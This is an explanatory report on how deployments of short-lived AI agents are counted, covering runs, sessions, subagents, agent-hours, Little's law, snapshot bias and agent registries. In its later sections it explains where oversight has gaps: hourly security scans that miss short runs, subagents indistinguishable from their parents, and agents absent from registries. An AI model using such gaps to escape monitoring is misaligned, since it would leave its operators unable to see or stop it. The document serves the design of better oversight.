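# Counting short-lived AI agents: how their deployment and use are measured and reported

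## What is one AI agent, and how long does it run?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to take actions towards a goal. The model only reads and writes text. When its text specifies an action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message, other software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then generates the next step. The loop ends when the model's output specifies no further action. Most of the evidence on agents in use comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the actions in the sample behind *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

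Most AI agents run only briefly. A firm can save one setup (a model with its instructions, tools and permissions) and start it ten thousand times in a day, for a few minutes each time. The saved setup is a configured agent, and each execution, from start to end, is an instance, or run. A registry is a list in which operators enter their agents or systems, usually before use. It would include this firm's agent once and would not record the ten thousand runs.

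People want the missing count of agents for different reasons. Safety teams need to know how many agents are acting without a person watching, and for how long at a stretch. Economists who treat agent activity as a sign of changing work need a unit that means the same thing from month to month. Billing is mostly based on tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. After an accident, investigators have to find the run that caused it, which may have ended months before.

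*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) builds a legal argument on a case in which a householder lets Claude speed up his internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in other companies' models, and three months later the FBI visits the householder about a defence contractor's network. By then some of the agents no longer exist, and it is unclear whether the Claudes were one agent or eighteen. The paper distinguishes tying an action to a responsible human ("thin" identity) from picking out a stable entity with goals of its own ("thick" identity). A good record of runs helps a great deal with thin identity but can't settle thick identity, because several runs may share one goal.

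### One request, many counts

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer starts a coding agent at 10:00 and asks it why a test fails. The agent reads files, runs commands and starts two helpers, one to search the project's history and one to read the documentation of an outside library. The first helper works for three minutes and the second for two, and each reports back and ends. At 10:06 the original agent has a fix and asks for permission to install a newer version of the library. The developer is in a meeting and doesn't approve until 10:36. At 10:40 the agent reports that the tests pass. At 10:50 she asks for a line in the change log, gets it a minute later and closes the program.

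| Unit | Meaning | Count in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Configured agent | A saved set-up from which any number of runs can start | 1 |
| Session | A linked series of requests that belong to one piece of work, possibly with pauses | 1 |
| Instance, or run | One execution of an agent, from its start until it ends | 3 |
| Subagent | An instance that another instance starts to do part of its work | 2 |
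| Turn | The stretch from when an agent starts working until it stops, asks a question or meets an interruption | 3, or 5 with the subagents' own |
| Model call | One request to the model, with its reply | 47 |
| Tool call | One action that an agent requests | 50 |
| Token | The unit of text a model reads or writes, and the usual unit of billing | 1.9 million read, 12,000 written |
| Concurrency | The number of instances running at the same moment | 3 at the peak |
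| Agent-hours | The running time of all instances added together | 16 minutes of work, 56 with the waits |

The token figures assume that each model call reads 40,000 tokens and writes 250. Calls read far more than they write because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger gap in a week of sampled records from GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, where the median call read 68,000 tokens and wrote 247.

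The same records provide a real-world version of the table. That week's activity in June 2026 can be counted as 13.5 million sessions, 95.1 million turns, 760.5 million model calls or 774.7 million tool calls. The paper's two token totals do not match. The abstract gives 95 trillion, while the description of the data gives 44.9 trillion read plus a relatively small number written.

These units don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. *SWE-chat*, a public collection of coding sessions by open-source developers, holds 6,000 sessions, more than 63,000 prompts and 355,000 tool calls, or between five and six tool calls per prompt. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found 10.8 tool calls per prompt.

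Even the number of turns depends on how the wait for a user's answer is treated. Anthropic stops timing a turn when Claude asks a question. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues analysed, Claude Code's question to its user is recorded as a tool call, and the wait for an answer as tool time. If the developer is in a meeting for half an hour before answering, the first method gives two short turns and the second gives one turn of forty minutes.

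The units someone can use to count agents depend on what data they have. An operator who keeps logs may have a trace, the linked record of one piece of work, made up of individual timed steps called spans. A model's developer can link requests inside its own products, but much of the traffic arrives through the API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to join separate API requests into sessions, so it sampled single tool calls instead. Someone with no logs can still start from inference compute, the computing power used to run trained models rather than train them. Coverage, the share of all relevant activity that a measurement captures, also depends on who is counting.

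### Where one run ends and the next begins

If the developer had gone home without answering and approved the installation the next morning, very little of the agent would have been running overnight. Serving systems keep a model's intermediate calculations in memory so that the next call can reuse them, but Liu and colleagues found that once a user had been idle for more than ten minutes, the typical next call could reuse them for at most 5% of its input. Only a saved conversation and perhaps an open window would have remained by morning.

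An agent's measured running time depends heavily on how a counter treats time spent waiting for the person. The average session in Zhu and colleagues' trace lasted 8.2 hours, 92.3% of it waiting, but when they capped every wait at one hour, the average fell to 1.8 hours. Without the cap, the 4,265 sessions were open for roughly 35,000 hours in total, and agents were working for 2,783 of those hours. Both totals are accurate, so a counter has to separate waiting time from working time and publish how long an instance must be silent before it counts as over.

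When someone closes a session and later reopens it with its old context, the new execution is a new instance but part of the same session, because it shares that context. However, products use the word "session" for different things. When GitHub Copilot's cloud agent works on a proposed code change (a pull request), each new comment addressed to it opens what GitHub calls a new session. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) describes one pull request with three such sessions, lasting about 17, 10 and 10 minutes, spread over a little more than six hours. Of the study's 7,581 pull requests, 3,205 drew at least one such comment, so the same work amounts to at least 10,786 sessions by GitHub's definition.

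Recorded starts and ends can also be wrong. Sohail and colleagues dropped 49 pull requests because a run had failed before doing any work, and one more because a run's duration counter had passed a year and was still climbing. A count of starts needs to require some minimum activity, and a count of hours needs to cap the length of any run with no recorded end.

When a conversation is copied, the work done before the copy can be counted more than once. If someone duplicates a conversation an hour into the work and lets ten copies continue, there are ten new instances, but the first hour should be counted only once, under the original. Subagents need a link to the instance that started them so that totals can be reported with and without them. In the TraceLab logs, 1,385 tool calls started subagents. If each call started one subagent and none of them had its own session entry, including them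 would add about a third to the count of 4,265 sessions.

An agent that runs every hour to check a mailbox is one configured agent and twenty-four instances a day. Counting is less straightforward when the instances share a memory. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) kept an agent going for tens of hours by resetting it every hour, after telling it five minutes beforehand to update its memory files. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, works through a paper in short runs of at most three results each, and its controlling script can pause when the account reaches its usage limit and resume when the limit resets. By the definitions above, each of these is a series of instances within one session. Each would be counted as many brief agents if only instances were reported, or as one long-running agent if only sessions were. It is sensible to report both counts and explain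 how the instances were joined.

The same experiment shows that a new turn doesn't always mean a person was paying attention. Whenever the agent stopped, a script told it to carry on, which started a new turn with nobody there. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a note from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a related problem. When one Claude Code session starts another, the opening message, which the model wrote, can look just like one that a person typed.

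### Published durations

The best-known figures on how long agents run are for single turns. Anthropic timed each Claude Code turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

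| Source | What the clock measured | Median | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code turns, to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | 99.9th percentile over 45 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex turns, to June 2026 | 38 seconds | 99th percentile 44 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | Copilot turns, June 2026 | 63 seconds | 90th percentile 6.5 minutes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex sessions, to June 2026 | 5.1 minutes | 99th percentile 206 hours |
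| Liu and colleagues | Copilot sessions, June 2026 | 4.2 minutes | 90th percentile about 3 hours |

The medians are closer than one might expect from such different groups of users, but they are approximate. The median turn is 26 seconds in the public version of the trace, according to the project's website, SyFI's *TraceLab*, compared with 38 seconds in the paper.

Turn length doesn't measure an agent's lifetime. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive sessions, reports about four turns in a typical session, and one instance may run through all of them. Turn length also undercounts parallel work. Two subagents that each run for ten minutes at the same time add ten minutes to a turn but twenty minutes to the total agent-hours. As Anthropic points out, faster models and more subagents shorten turns while harder tasks lengthen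 them, so the median can stay flat even as these factors change a great deal. Session length overstates how long an agent runs, since most of a session is spent waiting.

Medians also mislead because they don't reflect how much of the total working time comes from long turns. In the Copilot data, the median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the mean was 396 seconds, which is above the 90th percentile. The longest tenth of turns made up at least two thirds of the total working time, a lower bound that assumes every other turn ran as long as the published percentiles allow. For anyone worried about what agents do unobserved, that tenth matters much more than the median.

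Unattended runs are longer, but the evidence on them comes mostly from experiments. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs without internet access. Claude Opus 4.8 ran for an average of 85 minutes (range 10 to 177), and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, averaged 17.5 minutes (range 5 to 38). Run length also depends on the software around the model. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared six combinations of model and surrounding software on coding tasks and stopped any run that reached 20 minutes. The median completed run took from under 5 minutes to nearly 16, depending on the combination. Because of the cut-off, it is unknown how long the slowest runs would have lasted.

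Outside programming, there is little evidence beyond surveys. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked practitioners about agents in use or on trial. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 66% of the systems could take minutes or longer to respond. The answers date from 2025 and came largely through the researchers' professional networks, so they are a weak guide to late 2026.

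The large usage studies mostly leave out unattended work. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use from its 400,000 sessions and conceded that it is "a substantial share of activity". *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex use, also omits turns started by a batch script. Even so, it found that the median OpenAI employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026, and that employees at the 99th percentile had recently run about 71 hours of turns in an average day. The study counts overlapping turns in full, so 71 hours is equivalent to about three agents running around the clock for one person.

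## Should one count starts, agents running at once, or hours?

A count of agents covers either a period or a moment. The number of runs that started on Tuesday is a flow, and the number running at noon is a stock. A firm that starts 5,000 one-minute runs at 9 a.m. and no others has a flow of 5,000 for the day and a stock of zero at noon. Agent-hours measure total running time, so ten agent-hours can come from one agent that runs for ten hours or from 600 agents that run for a minute each.

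### Little's law

A theorem from the mathematics of queues, known as Little's law, ties the stock to the flow:

*average concurrency = starts per unit of time × average duration*

If 60 runs start every hour and the average run lasts ten minutes, then on average ten are running. John Little published a proof of this relationship in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a version that takes only a few lines. On a chart of the number of agents running against time, each run adds a strip one agent high and as long as the run lasted, so the area under the line is the total running time of all the agents. Dividing that area by the length of the period gives the average concurrency, and dividing it by the number of runs gives the average duration. Average concurrency therefore equals the number of runs per unit of time multiplied by the average duration.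 Little's physical explanation is that a customer waiting in a queue adds to the count of customers and to the total waiting time simultaneously.

In the example of the developer with the failing test, the agent was open for 51 minutes and its two subagents for three and two, 56 minutes in all. Three starts in 51 minutes, at an average of 18.7 minutes each, give an average concurrency of 1.1. If only working time counts, the three runs total 16 minutes and the average concurrency is 0.3. The law holds under either definition of "running", but the stock and the duration must use the same one. Someone who took the stock from a list of open sessions and the duration from a log of working time would calculate ten or eleven starts instead of three.

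Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, point out that the law holds regardless of the order in which the system handles its items, how many servers it has or how widely the durations vary. The usual statement of the law assumes a steady state, in which the rate of starts and the typical duration don't drift. But the equation is also exact for any period that begins and ends with nothing running, however uneven the activity in between. Their example is a supermarket, which is empty at opening and closing and has very different customers at different hours.

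Large fleets of agents are never empty, so a daily count is subject to what Little and Graves call end effects. Suppose 30,000 agents are always running, for eight hours each. There are 90,000 starts a day, but 30,000 runs from the day before are still going at midnight. Little's proof for this case uses all 120,000 runs present during the day, but only the time that falls inside the day, an average of six hours per run. The equation still balances, though a reader would expect 90,000 runs of eight hours. The leftover runs add only about 1% to a month's count, and if runs last ten minutes, they add less than 1% even to a day's count.

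The average duration in the formula must be the mean. Most published durations are medians, which make the calculated concurrency much too low. The mean must also cover the same period and users as the starts. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that Claude Code requests about backend architecture and API debugging fall at weekends, while those about designing AI agents increase. A mean duration measured on weekdays may therefore be wrong for a Sunday.

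### From 30,000 agents to a number of starts

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, as Soni reported for Reuters. That is a stock. Multiplied by 24 hours, it gives 720,000 agent-hours a day whatever the length of the runs. The number of starts is the agent-hours divided by the average duration:

| Average duration of a run | Starts a day | Agent-hours a day |
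|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4,320,000 | 720,000 |
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| 8 hours | 90,000 | 720,000 |

The number of starts therefore differs by a factor of 48 across durations that are all plausible for agents doing research and engineering. A reader who knows only the 30,000 figure can't tell whether Anthropic started a hundred thousand agents a day or several million.

Concurrency can also stay flat while activity grows. AWS's *Understanding Lambda Event Function scaling*, the documentation for an Amazon cloud service that runs short programs on request, uses the same formula to estimate the capacity customers need. In its example, 100 requests a second that take half a second each produce a concurrency of 50. If the requests double to 200 a second and each takes half as long, concurrency is still 50. Similarly, if a company's agents became twice as fast and it gave them twice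 as many jobs, the number running at once would not change.

### What a snapshot catches

A natural way to count agents is to look at what is running now. This works for concurrency, but it gives a distorted picture of what runs are like, because a long run is there to be seen for longer. Suppose that every hour a firm starts 990 runs that last one minute and ten that last ten hours. Little showed that the law holds for each class of items separately, so the two kinds can go through the formula one at a time:

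| Kind of run | Starts an hour | Share of starts | Running at any moment, on average | Share of those running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 990 | 99% | 16.5 | 14% |
| Ten hours | 10 | 1% | 100 | 86% |

This firm would appear to use agents for quick errands in a log of starts, but for all-day projects in a snapshot. In general, one kind of run's share of a snapshot is its share of starts multiplied by its duration and divided by the average duration of all runs. The firm's runs last seven minutes on average, but those in a snapshot average 8.6 hours. Using the median duration of one minute in Little's formula, instead of the average, would give a concurrency of about 17 rather than 116.5.

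The maternity ward that Little and Graves use as an example has a milder version of the same bias. There, 90% of mothers stay for two days and the other 10% stay for an average of seven, so the longer-staying group makes up 28% of the mothers in the ward at any time. The effect can be much larger with agents because their durations vary much more. Since the longest tenth of Copilot turns account for at least two thirds of working time, they also make up at least two thirds of the turns in progress at a typical moment. Sampling tool calls has a related bias towards deployments that make many of them.

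An observer who knows how long each run eventually lasted can correct the distortion by dividing the number of runs of each length by that length. In the example, 16.5 runs divided by one minute gives 990 starts an hour, and 100 runs divided by ten hours gives ten. But a snapshot shows only how long each run has lasted so far. A ten-hour run is on average five hours old when the snapshot is taken, and in its first minute it may look exactly like a one-minute run. The observer therefore has to wait until the runs have ended or use durations from a log.

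Many security tools take snapshots at regular intervals, and whether they ever see a particular run depends on its length. Suppose a scan happens every hour and takes no time. A five-minute run will be going at the time of the next scan only if it started in the last five minutes before it. If the run is equally likely to start at any point in the hour, the chance of that is five in sixty. So, for a run of duration *d* and a scan every *s*:

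*chance that a scan catches the run = d ÷ s, up to a maximum of 1*

An hourly scan has about an 8% chance of catching a five-minute run and a 1.25% chance of catching a 45-second run. It is certain to catch a run of an hour or more, and it counts a very long one repeatedly. If the firm in the table scanned hourly for a day, it would catch all 240 of its ten-hour runs, ten times each, but only about 396 of its 23,760 one-minute runs. To have a 90% chance of catching a 45-second run, the firm would need to scan every 50 seconds.

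Scans do better at finding configured agents, because each agent has many chances to be seen. If a configured agent runs for five minutes at 24 unrelated times during the day, hourly scans have about an 88% chance of detecting at least one run. For 45-second runs, the chance is 26%. These figures assume that start times are unrelated to scan times, which is often untrue of scheduled work. If an agent starts every hour on the hour and runs for five minutes, scans at two minutes past will always detect it, but scans at half past never will. Choosing scan times at random removes this problem, although it doesn't raise the average chance of detecting a short run.

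### Peaks and subagents

Little's law gives only averages. Little and Graves note that the maternity ward has 12.5 mothers in it on average but clearly needs more than 13 beds. The gap between peak and average can be far wider for agents, because software can start thousands at once. A firm that runs 6,000 ten-minute agents a day uses 1,000 agent-hours and has an average of about 42 agents running at once over the 24 hours. If it spreads the starts evenly over an eight-hour working day, about 125 run at once during that day. If it starts them all at 2 a.m., 6,000 run at once for ten minutes and none run for the rest of the day.

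Anyone who has to provide capacity, or who might have to stop every agent at once, needs to know the peak number running at once. AWS gives the example of a program that handles five to ten requests at a time on average but 20 at its busiest, and advises customers to prepare for at least 20 if they need a fast response every time. A published peak should state the interval over which it was measured, because the highest one-second count may be well above the highest hourly average. Agent-hours can be added across operators, but peaks can be added only if they happened at the same moment.

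A limit on concurrency also limits the peak that can be recorded. Coder sells software for running coding agents, and its *Licensing & usage* documentation describes licences that allow five active agents at a time and queue any others. The peak under such a licence can't exceed five, even if fifty jobs are waiting. Coder's larger licence has no such limit and draws on a shared pool of purchased agent-hours. For that licence, the company collects an hourly total of running time. A total of one hour in a given hour means that the average concurrency was one, but it doesn't distinguish one agent that worked throughout from sixty that each worked for a minute.

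Subagents raise the number of starts and the peak concurrency even when the amount of work stays the same. Suppose one agent needs an hour to read and summarise ten long documents. A later version of the software gives each document to a separate subagent, and the ten subagents run at once for six minutes while the original agent waits. Starts and peak concurrency both rise from one to eleven, but the summaries are the same and the reading still takes 60 minutes of agent time. Average concurrency over the day hardly changes, because the extra instances are open for only six minutes.

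The waiting parent adds six more minutes if its time counts as running. Coder leaves that time out because the subagents record their own work. This rule makes sense for agent-hours, since the same six minutes would otherwise count once for the parent and again for every subagent. But the job usually takes more tokens after the split, because each subagent must read its own instructions and any background it needs.

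### Hours, tool calls, tokens and spending

Agent-hours are the most natural measure of volume because they add up across operators and don't depend on how often a long job restarts, but "running" has several meanings. Coder counts the time a model spends producing a response, including any tools that the model's provider runs as part of it. It leaves out failed calls, tools that run on the customer's side, and time spent waiting for users. If an agent generates text for ten minutes and the customer's computer then spends fifty minutes running tests, Coder would record ten minutes rather than the full hour.

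Anthropic has published agent-hours as a ratio to human hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the company's study of its own workforce, in which agents' hours overtook employees' hours in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. The two figures don't show how fast agent-hours grew, because they cover different agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* explains that the March total includes autonomous agents, while the sixfold ratio covers only interactive agents that employees direct. The ratio also varies within the company, and Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* puts it at 19 to one in the research organisations.

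The 30,000 agents on Anthropic's platform amount to about five million agent-hours a week. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees, who would work 140,000 to 175,000 hours at 40 to 50 hours each, so the ratio would be roughly 30 to one. Autonomous agents may account for most of the gap between this ratio and the six-to-one figure, but how waiting is counted could also matter. Anthropic found that 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. If the six-to-one figure included those waits, the agents' working time would be about 1.2 times that of the employees.

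Tool calls are closer to what agents do, but the amount of work in each call varies. A model may run ten commands one at a time, or write a short script that runs all ten and counts as one call. Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If those came from the same 30,000 agents, each made about 45 an hour on average.

Tokens measure the load on the model. Most of them come from rereading the conversation, so changing how the software trims old text can cut the total even if the agents do the same work. Different models also divide text into tokens differently. Spending is a useful measure because customers presumably think the result is worth the price, but prices change, many subscriptions charge a flat fee, and a developer's use of its own models may have no price.

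A hypothetical job shows how faster models and cheaper tokens affect each measure. The job takes an agent one hour, with 40 minutes spent generating text and 20 minutes running tools, and the tokens cost $3 per million. In the last column, the user runs the job twice because of the lower price and keeps the better result.

| Measure | At first | Text generation twice as fast | Token price halved | Price halved, job run twice |
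|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Agent-hours | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 2 |
| Tool calls | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Tokens | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Spending | $6 | $6 | $3 | $6 |

The user ends up with one finished job in every column. Faster models reduce agent-hours for the same work, but by less than the gain in speed, because the tools take as long as before. Cheaper tokens lower spending at first, but once people respond by using more, spending may return to its old level while every other measure doubles. If both speed and prices change over a year, none of these series alone shows how much more work agents did. Interpreting them would require a series that counts finished tasks.

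### Matching the measure to the question

Exposure to harm depends on what agents can do as well as on how many there are. An agent can delete a database within seconds of starting, so for that kind of accident, counting actions with lasting effects is more useful than measuring running time. In Anthropic's sample of API traffic, only 0.8% of tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. For slower dangers, such as an agent gradually gaining access to more systems, unattended agent-hours are more informative.

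The load on human reviewers can be almost unrelated to the number of agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic screens every action automatically, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and passes about 50 of them to people. If these transcripts also came from the 30,000 agents, people review about one for every 100,000 agent-hours. Employees who direct agents have a much heavier load. If each agent asks a question every half hour and an answer takes three minutes, ten agents fill a person's day. Anthropic's study found that even nontechnical employees would need about half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

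None of the volume measures shows how many people or firms are responsible for agents. A million runs could come from one operator or from a million, so finding out requires a count of operators.

| Question | Measure to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| How often could an agent have done lasting harm? | Tool calls with effects outside the run, sorted by whether anyone can reverse them | A total of all tool calls consists largely of harmless steps |
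| How long did agents act with nobody watching? | Unattended agent-hours, with the longest runs listed separately | Time spent waiting is not time spent acting |
| How many agents might someone have to stop at once? | Peak concurrency, including subagents | An average, or a limit on concurrency, can hide the demand |
| How many runs must investigators be able to trace? | Starts, with each subagent linked to its parent | Periodic scans miss most short runs |
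| How much work reaches human reviewers? | Questions and escalated cases per hour, and minutes spent on each | More agents need not mean more cases |
| How much do agents contribute to the economy? | Finished tasks, alongside agent-hours and spending | Speed and prices change from year to year |
| How heavily do agents use the models? | Tokens read and written, by model | Repeated reading of the same text inflates the total |
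| How many people or firms are accountable? | Distinct operators | One operator may have several accounts |

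## What do agent registries count, and what do they miss?

A registry should be the best place to find the number of operators, because an entry normally has room for an owner's name. But most registries of AI agents list configured agents, and companies tend to publish the length of the list as if it were the size of a workforce. *Prosus deploys 37 000 AI agents in 'AI-first' pivot* (Mawson, 2026) reports one such total from Prosus, an e-commerce group. The 37,000 are agents that Prosus has set up, whereas Anthropic's slightly lower figure of 30,000 is for agents working on its platform at the same moment. If each Prosus agent handles one job at a time, all 37,000 would have to run for about 81% of the time to match Anthropic's figure. At least one probably runs much less than that, because it compiles a newsletter for a single executive at weekends.

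### What one entry stands for

A company inventory lists the agents available to a firm's staff. Microsoft sells one called Agent 365. Microsoft defines its headline total as every agent in the customer's catalogue, whether Microsoft, an outside supplier or the customer's own employees built it. Each entry describes one configured agent, with details such as its owner, source platform and intended users.

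Many registry entries are created automatically. Microsoft registers its own agents and those that employees make in Copilot Studio, its agent-building tool. An administrator can also connect another firm's platform so that the software copies in its agents, an option that Microsoft introduced in preview for AWS and Google Cloud. Express Computer's *Salesforce moves to rein in ‘agent sprawl’ with expanded MuleSoft Agent Fabric* describes a similar product, with scanners that monitor several cloud platforms and register any agent they find. Staff can also add home-made agents by entering a web address.

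Removing agents depends more on people. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves, and teams have to keep confirming that they are responsible for theirs. Administrators can also delete agents they judge redundant or abandoned. In March 2026 a customer asked how to notify owners when their agents had gone unused for 30 days. Microsoft (2026) replied that Agent 365 had no setting for this yet, but that the customer could write a rule that responds to inactivity.

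An identity directory issues the accounts that agents use to sign in to other systems. In Microsoft Entra Agent ID, each account, called an agent identity, is created from a blueprint, a template that holds what agents of that kind have in common. Microsoft gives the example of a sales assistant that a company deploys separately for North America, South America, large businesses, smaller businesses and startups. The directory contains one blueprint and five agent identities. If each of the five agents handled 200 requests a day and used two subagents for each request, there would be 3,000 runs a day, but the directory would still contain only five identities.

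Some tools create these entries automatically. When someone builds the first agent in a project on Foundry, another Microsoft platform, Microsoft adds a default blueprint. Identities last until someone deletes them, either individually or all at once by deleting the blueprint they came from. Customers can restore deleted entries for 30 days.

Microsoft's admin centre calls an agent an "agent instance" if a developer has extended it with the Agent 365 toolkit, which gives it one of these identities. Such an agent can run any number of times, so by the definitions above it is a configured agent, not an instance.

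Public directories are open to people outside any one company. One example is Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026. An entry there is an account with a name and a key, and anyone could make one by sending the site a request. The sample record in *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, has no end date.

Academic researchers also compile indexes of agents, such as the AI Agent Index. Each entry describes a product, however many people use it. The entries help readers compare products but don't show how often people run them.

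| Type of registry | What one entry stands for | Who makes it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company inventory, such as Agent 365 | A configured agent | The platform where someone built it, a scanner, or a member of staff | When its owner leaves or an administrator deletes it |
| Identity directory, such as Entra Agent ID | One deployment of an agent, with its own account | A developer or an automatic tool | When someone deletes it or its blueprint |
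| Public directory, such as Moltbook | An account that claims to belong to an agent | Anyone | On no set date |
| Research index | A product | The researchers | When a new edition leaves it out |

### Busy entries and idle ones

One registry entry can represent a very large number of runs. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Puts Agent 365 to Work Managing Its Own AI Agent Explosion* (2026) reports that Cowork, an agent that Microsoft's staff use, had 58,000 active users. If each of them started it once a day, that entry would represent 58,000 runs a day. At Prosus, thousands of employees rely on one data analysis agent, which other agents also use, and more than 200 people use another agent every day to prepare for meetings with restaurants. The newsletter agent runs for 0.1% of the week if it takes ten minutes each weekend. Each of these three agents adds one to the count of 37,000.

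Other entries hardly run at all. Microsoft's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing the First Frontier Suite built on Intelligence + Trust*, reports that the company could see more than 500,000 agents in its own organisation, and that over the previous 28 days agents had produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees. That is about one response per agent every eight days. On an average day, at least 87% or so of the agents, about 435,000, gave no employee a response. Some of these may have been doing scheduled work that doesn't produce a response, but that seems unlikely to explain most of them.

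Agent 365 shows customers a measure of use beside the registry total. This measure, "agent run-time", adds up the hours from the start of each user request to its completion over the last 30 days. A customer with 10,000 registry entries and 5,000 hours of run-time would have an average of about seven agents running at once. Because run-time is measured from a user's request, it may leave out scheduled runs.

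The marketing company SOCi (2026) announced in May that it had deployed more than 300,000 agents, which were on track to carry out more than 20 million tasks a year. That is about 67 tasks per agent a year, or one every five and a half days. SOCi doesn't say how long a task takes. If each takes five minutes, Little's law implies that an average of about 190 agents are running at once. Even if each takes an hour, the average is only about 2,300.

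SOCi sells to chains with many branches and deploys agents at each branch to handle search listings, social media and reviews. If it counts one agent for each of these three jobs per branch, a chain with 660 branches would have 1,980 agents. The total would then mostly reflect how many branches the customers have. SOCi says it had 66,400 agents a year earlier, but without a task figure for that year, readers can't tell whether the work grew as fast.

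A count of agents created also never falls unless someone subtracts those no longer in use. Landymore's *Double Triple Quadruple Agents* reports that the chief information officer of DaVita, a kidney care company, told the Wall Street Journal that employees had created more than 10,000 agents. The same article describes FICO, a credit-scoring company whose 3,500 employees create dozens of agents a day. Even at 24 per working day, the count would grow by 6,000 a year, including if every agent were abandoned the day it was created. DaVita evidently has data on each agent's use, which would be more informative than the total it gave. According to Infobae, it built a platform that reduces the computing power available to agents that perform badly and spends more on those that perform well, which would be hard to do without such data.

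These differences in what counts as an agent may also affect forecasts. Gartner, a research firm, predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will use more than 150,000 agents in 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with what registries contain. Microsoft had more than 100,000 agents when it announced Agent 365 in late 2025, which is enough to raise the mean across all 500 companies to 200. Gartner may have meant a typical company rather than the mean, or counted only substantial agents in regular use. If the 2028 figure includes every small agent that an employee sets up, part of the predicted growth would come from a looser definition.

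### Many entries for one operator

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. At the end of January 2026, Wiz's researchers found that a configuration fault let outsiders read the site's database, which listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. The site did not limit how fast people could create accounts, so anyone could have registered millions with a short program. It also could not check whether an account belonged to an AI model or to a person with a script.

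Wiz examined the database itself, which makes its figures much better evidence than a company's announcement. Fortune (2026) and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* repeat Wiz's numbers, so they don't confirm them independently. The 17,000 figure counts owner accounts, so someone with two accounts would appear twice. A typical owner may also have had far fewer agents than the average of 88. If a single program had created a million of the agent accounts, the other half a million would average about 29 per owner.

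Employees can also create duplicate agents without trying to inflate the total. Magnum Ice Cream's chief information officer for the Americas told the Wall Street Journal that he expects many employees to build the same types of agent, and that the company will have to consolidate them. If 50 salespeople each set up an agent to summarise the week's orders, the inventory gains 50 entries. Replacing them with one shared agent would cut the total by 49 without changing the work done.

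### Agents without an entry

Subagents are the hardest to register, because they are created during a run and may last only minutes. In the example of the developer with the failing test, a registry might list the coding agent but would omit the two helpers. If a subagent signs in with its parent's account, other systems can't tell it apart from its parent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned that there was no method for determining when an agent had created a subagent. They point out that this makes a malfunctioning agent harder to stop, because someone may have to stop its subagents too.

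Registries also miss agents that employees build with tools the registry doesn't cover. Most platforms can track only the agents built on them, according to Help Net Security's *Dataiku Agent Management reveals unmonitored AI agents* (2026), an article about a product that tries to combine the separate lists. Coverage is uneven even within one supplier's products. Microsoft's overview, for example, can show unfinished agents from Copilot Studio but not from its other building tools. Microsoft also advises developers against setting up an agent as an ordinary application, because the agent then gets an account but isn't listed as an agent.

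Agents that run on an employee's own computer may never use a company platform. In May, Microsoft (2026) added a search for such agents on Windows machines. It initially covered only OpenClaw, but Microsoft planned to add others, such as Claude Code.

*Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026) reports an account from CrowdStrike, a security company with a product to sell, of an unnamed Fortune 500 customer that had approved 300 agents and found 18,000 active on its computers. The 18,000 included well-known coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, so the two figures may count different things. If the company approved Claude Code once, as a product, and the search counted it separately on every laptop, thousands of the extra agents would be legitimate. With three such tools each, 6,000 engineers would be enough to reach 18,000. CrowdStrike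 would not say how many of the 17,700 extra agents were in use without permission.

Whether a discovery tool misses short runs depends on what it looks for. A scanner that reads a platform's list of saved agent set-ups will find an agent that last ran a month ago as easily as one that is running now. But it will miss an agent that exists only while it runs, such as one that a script assembles from a model, instructions and a few tools, uses for five minutes and then discards. An hourly scan for running programs would usually miss that agent too. Software that logs every program start avoids the timing problem, but only on machines that have it installed.

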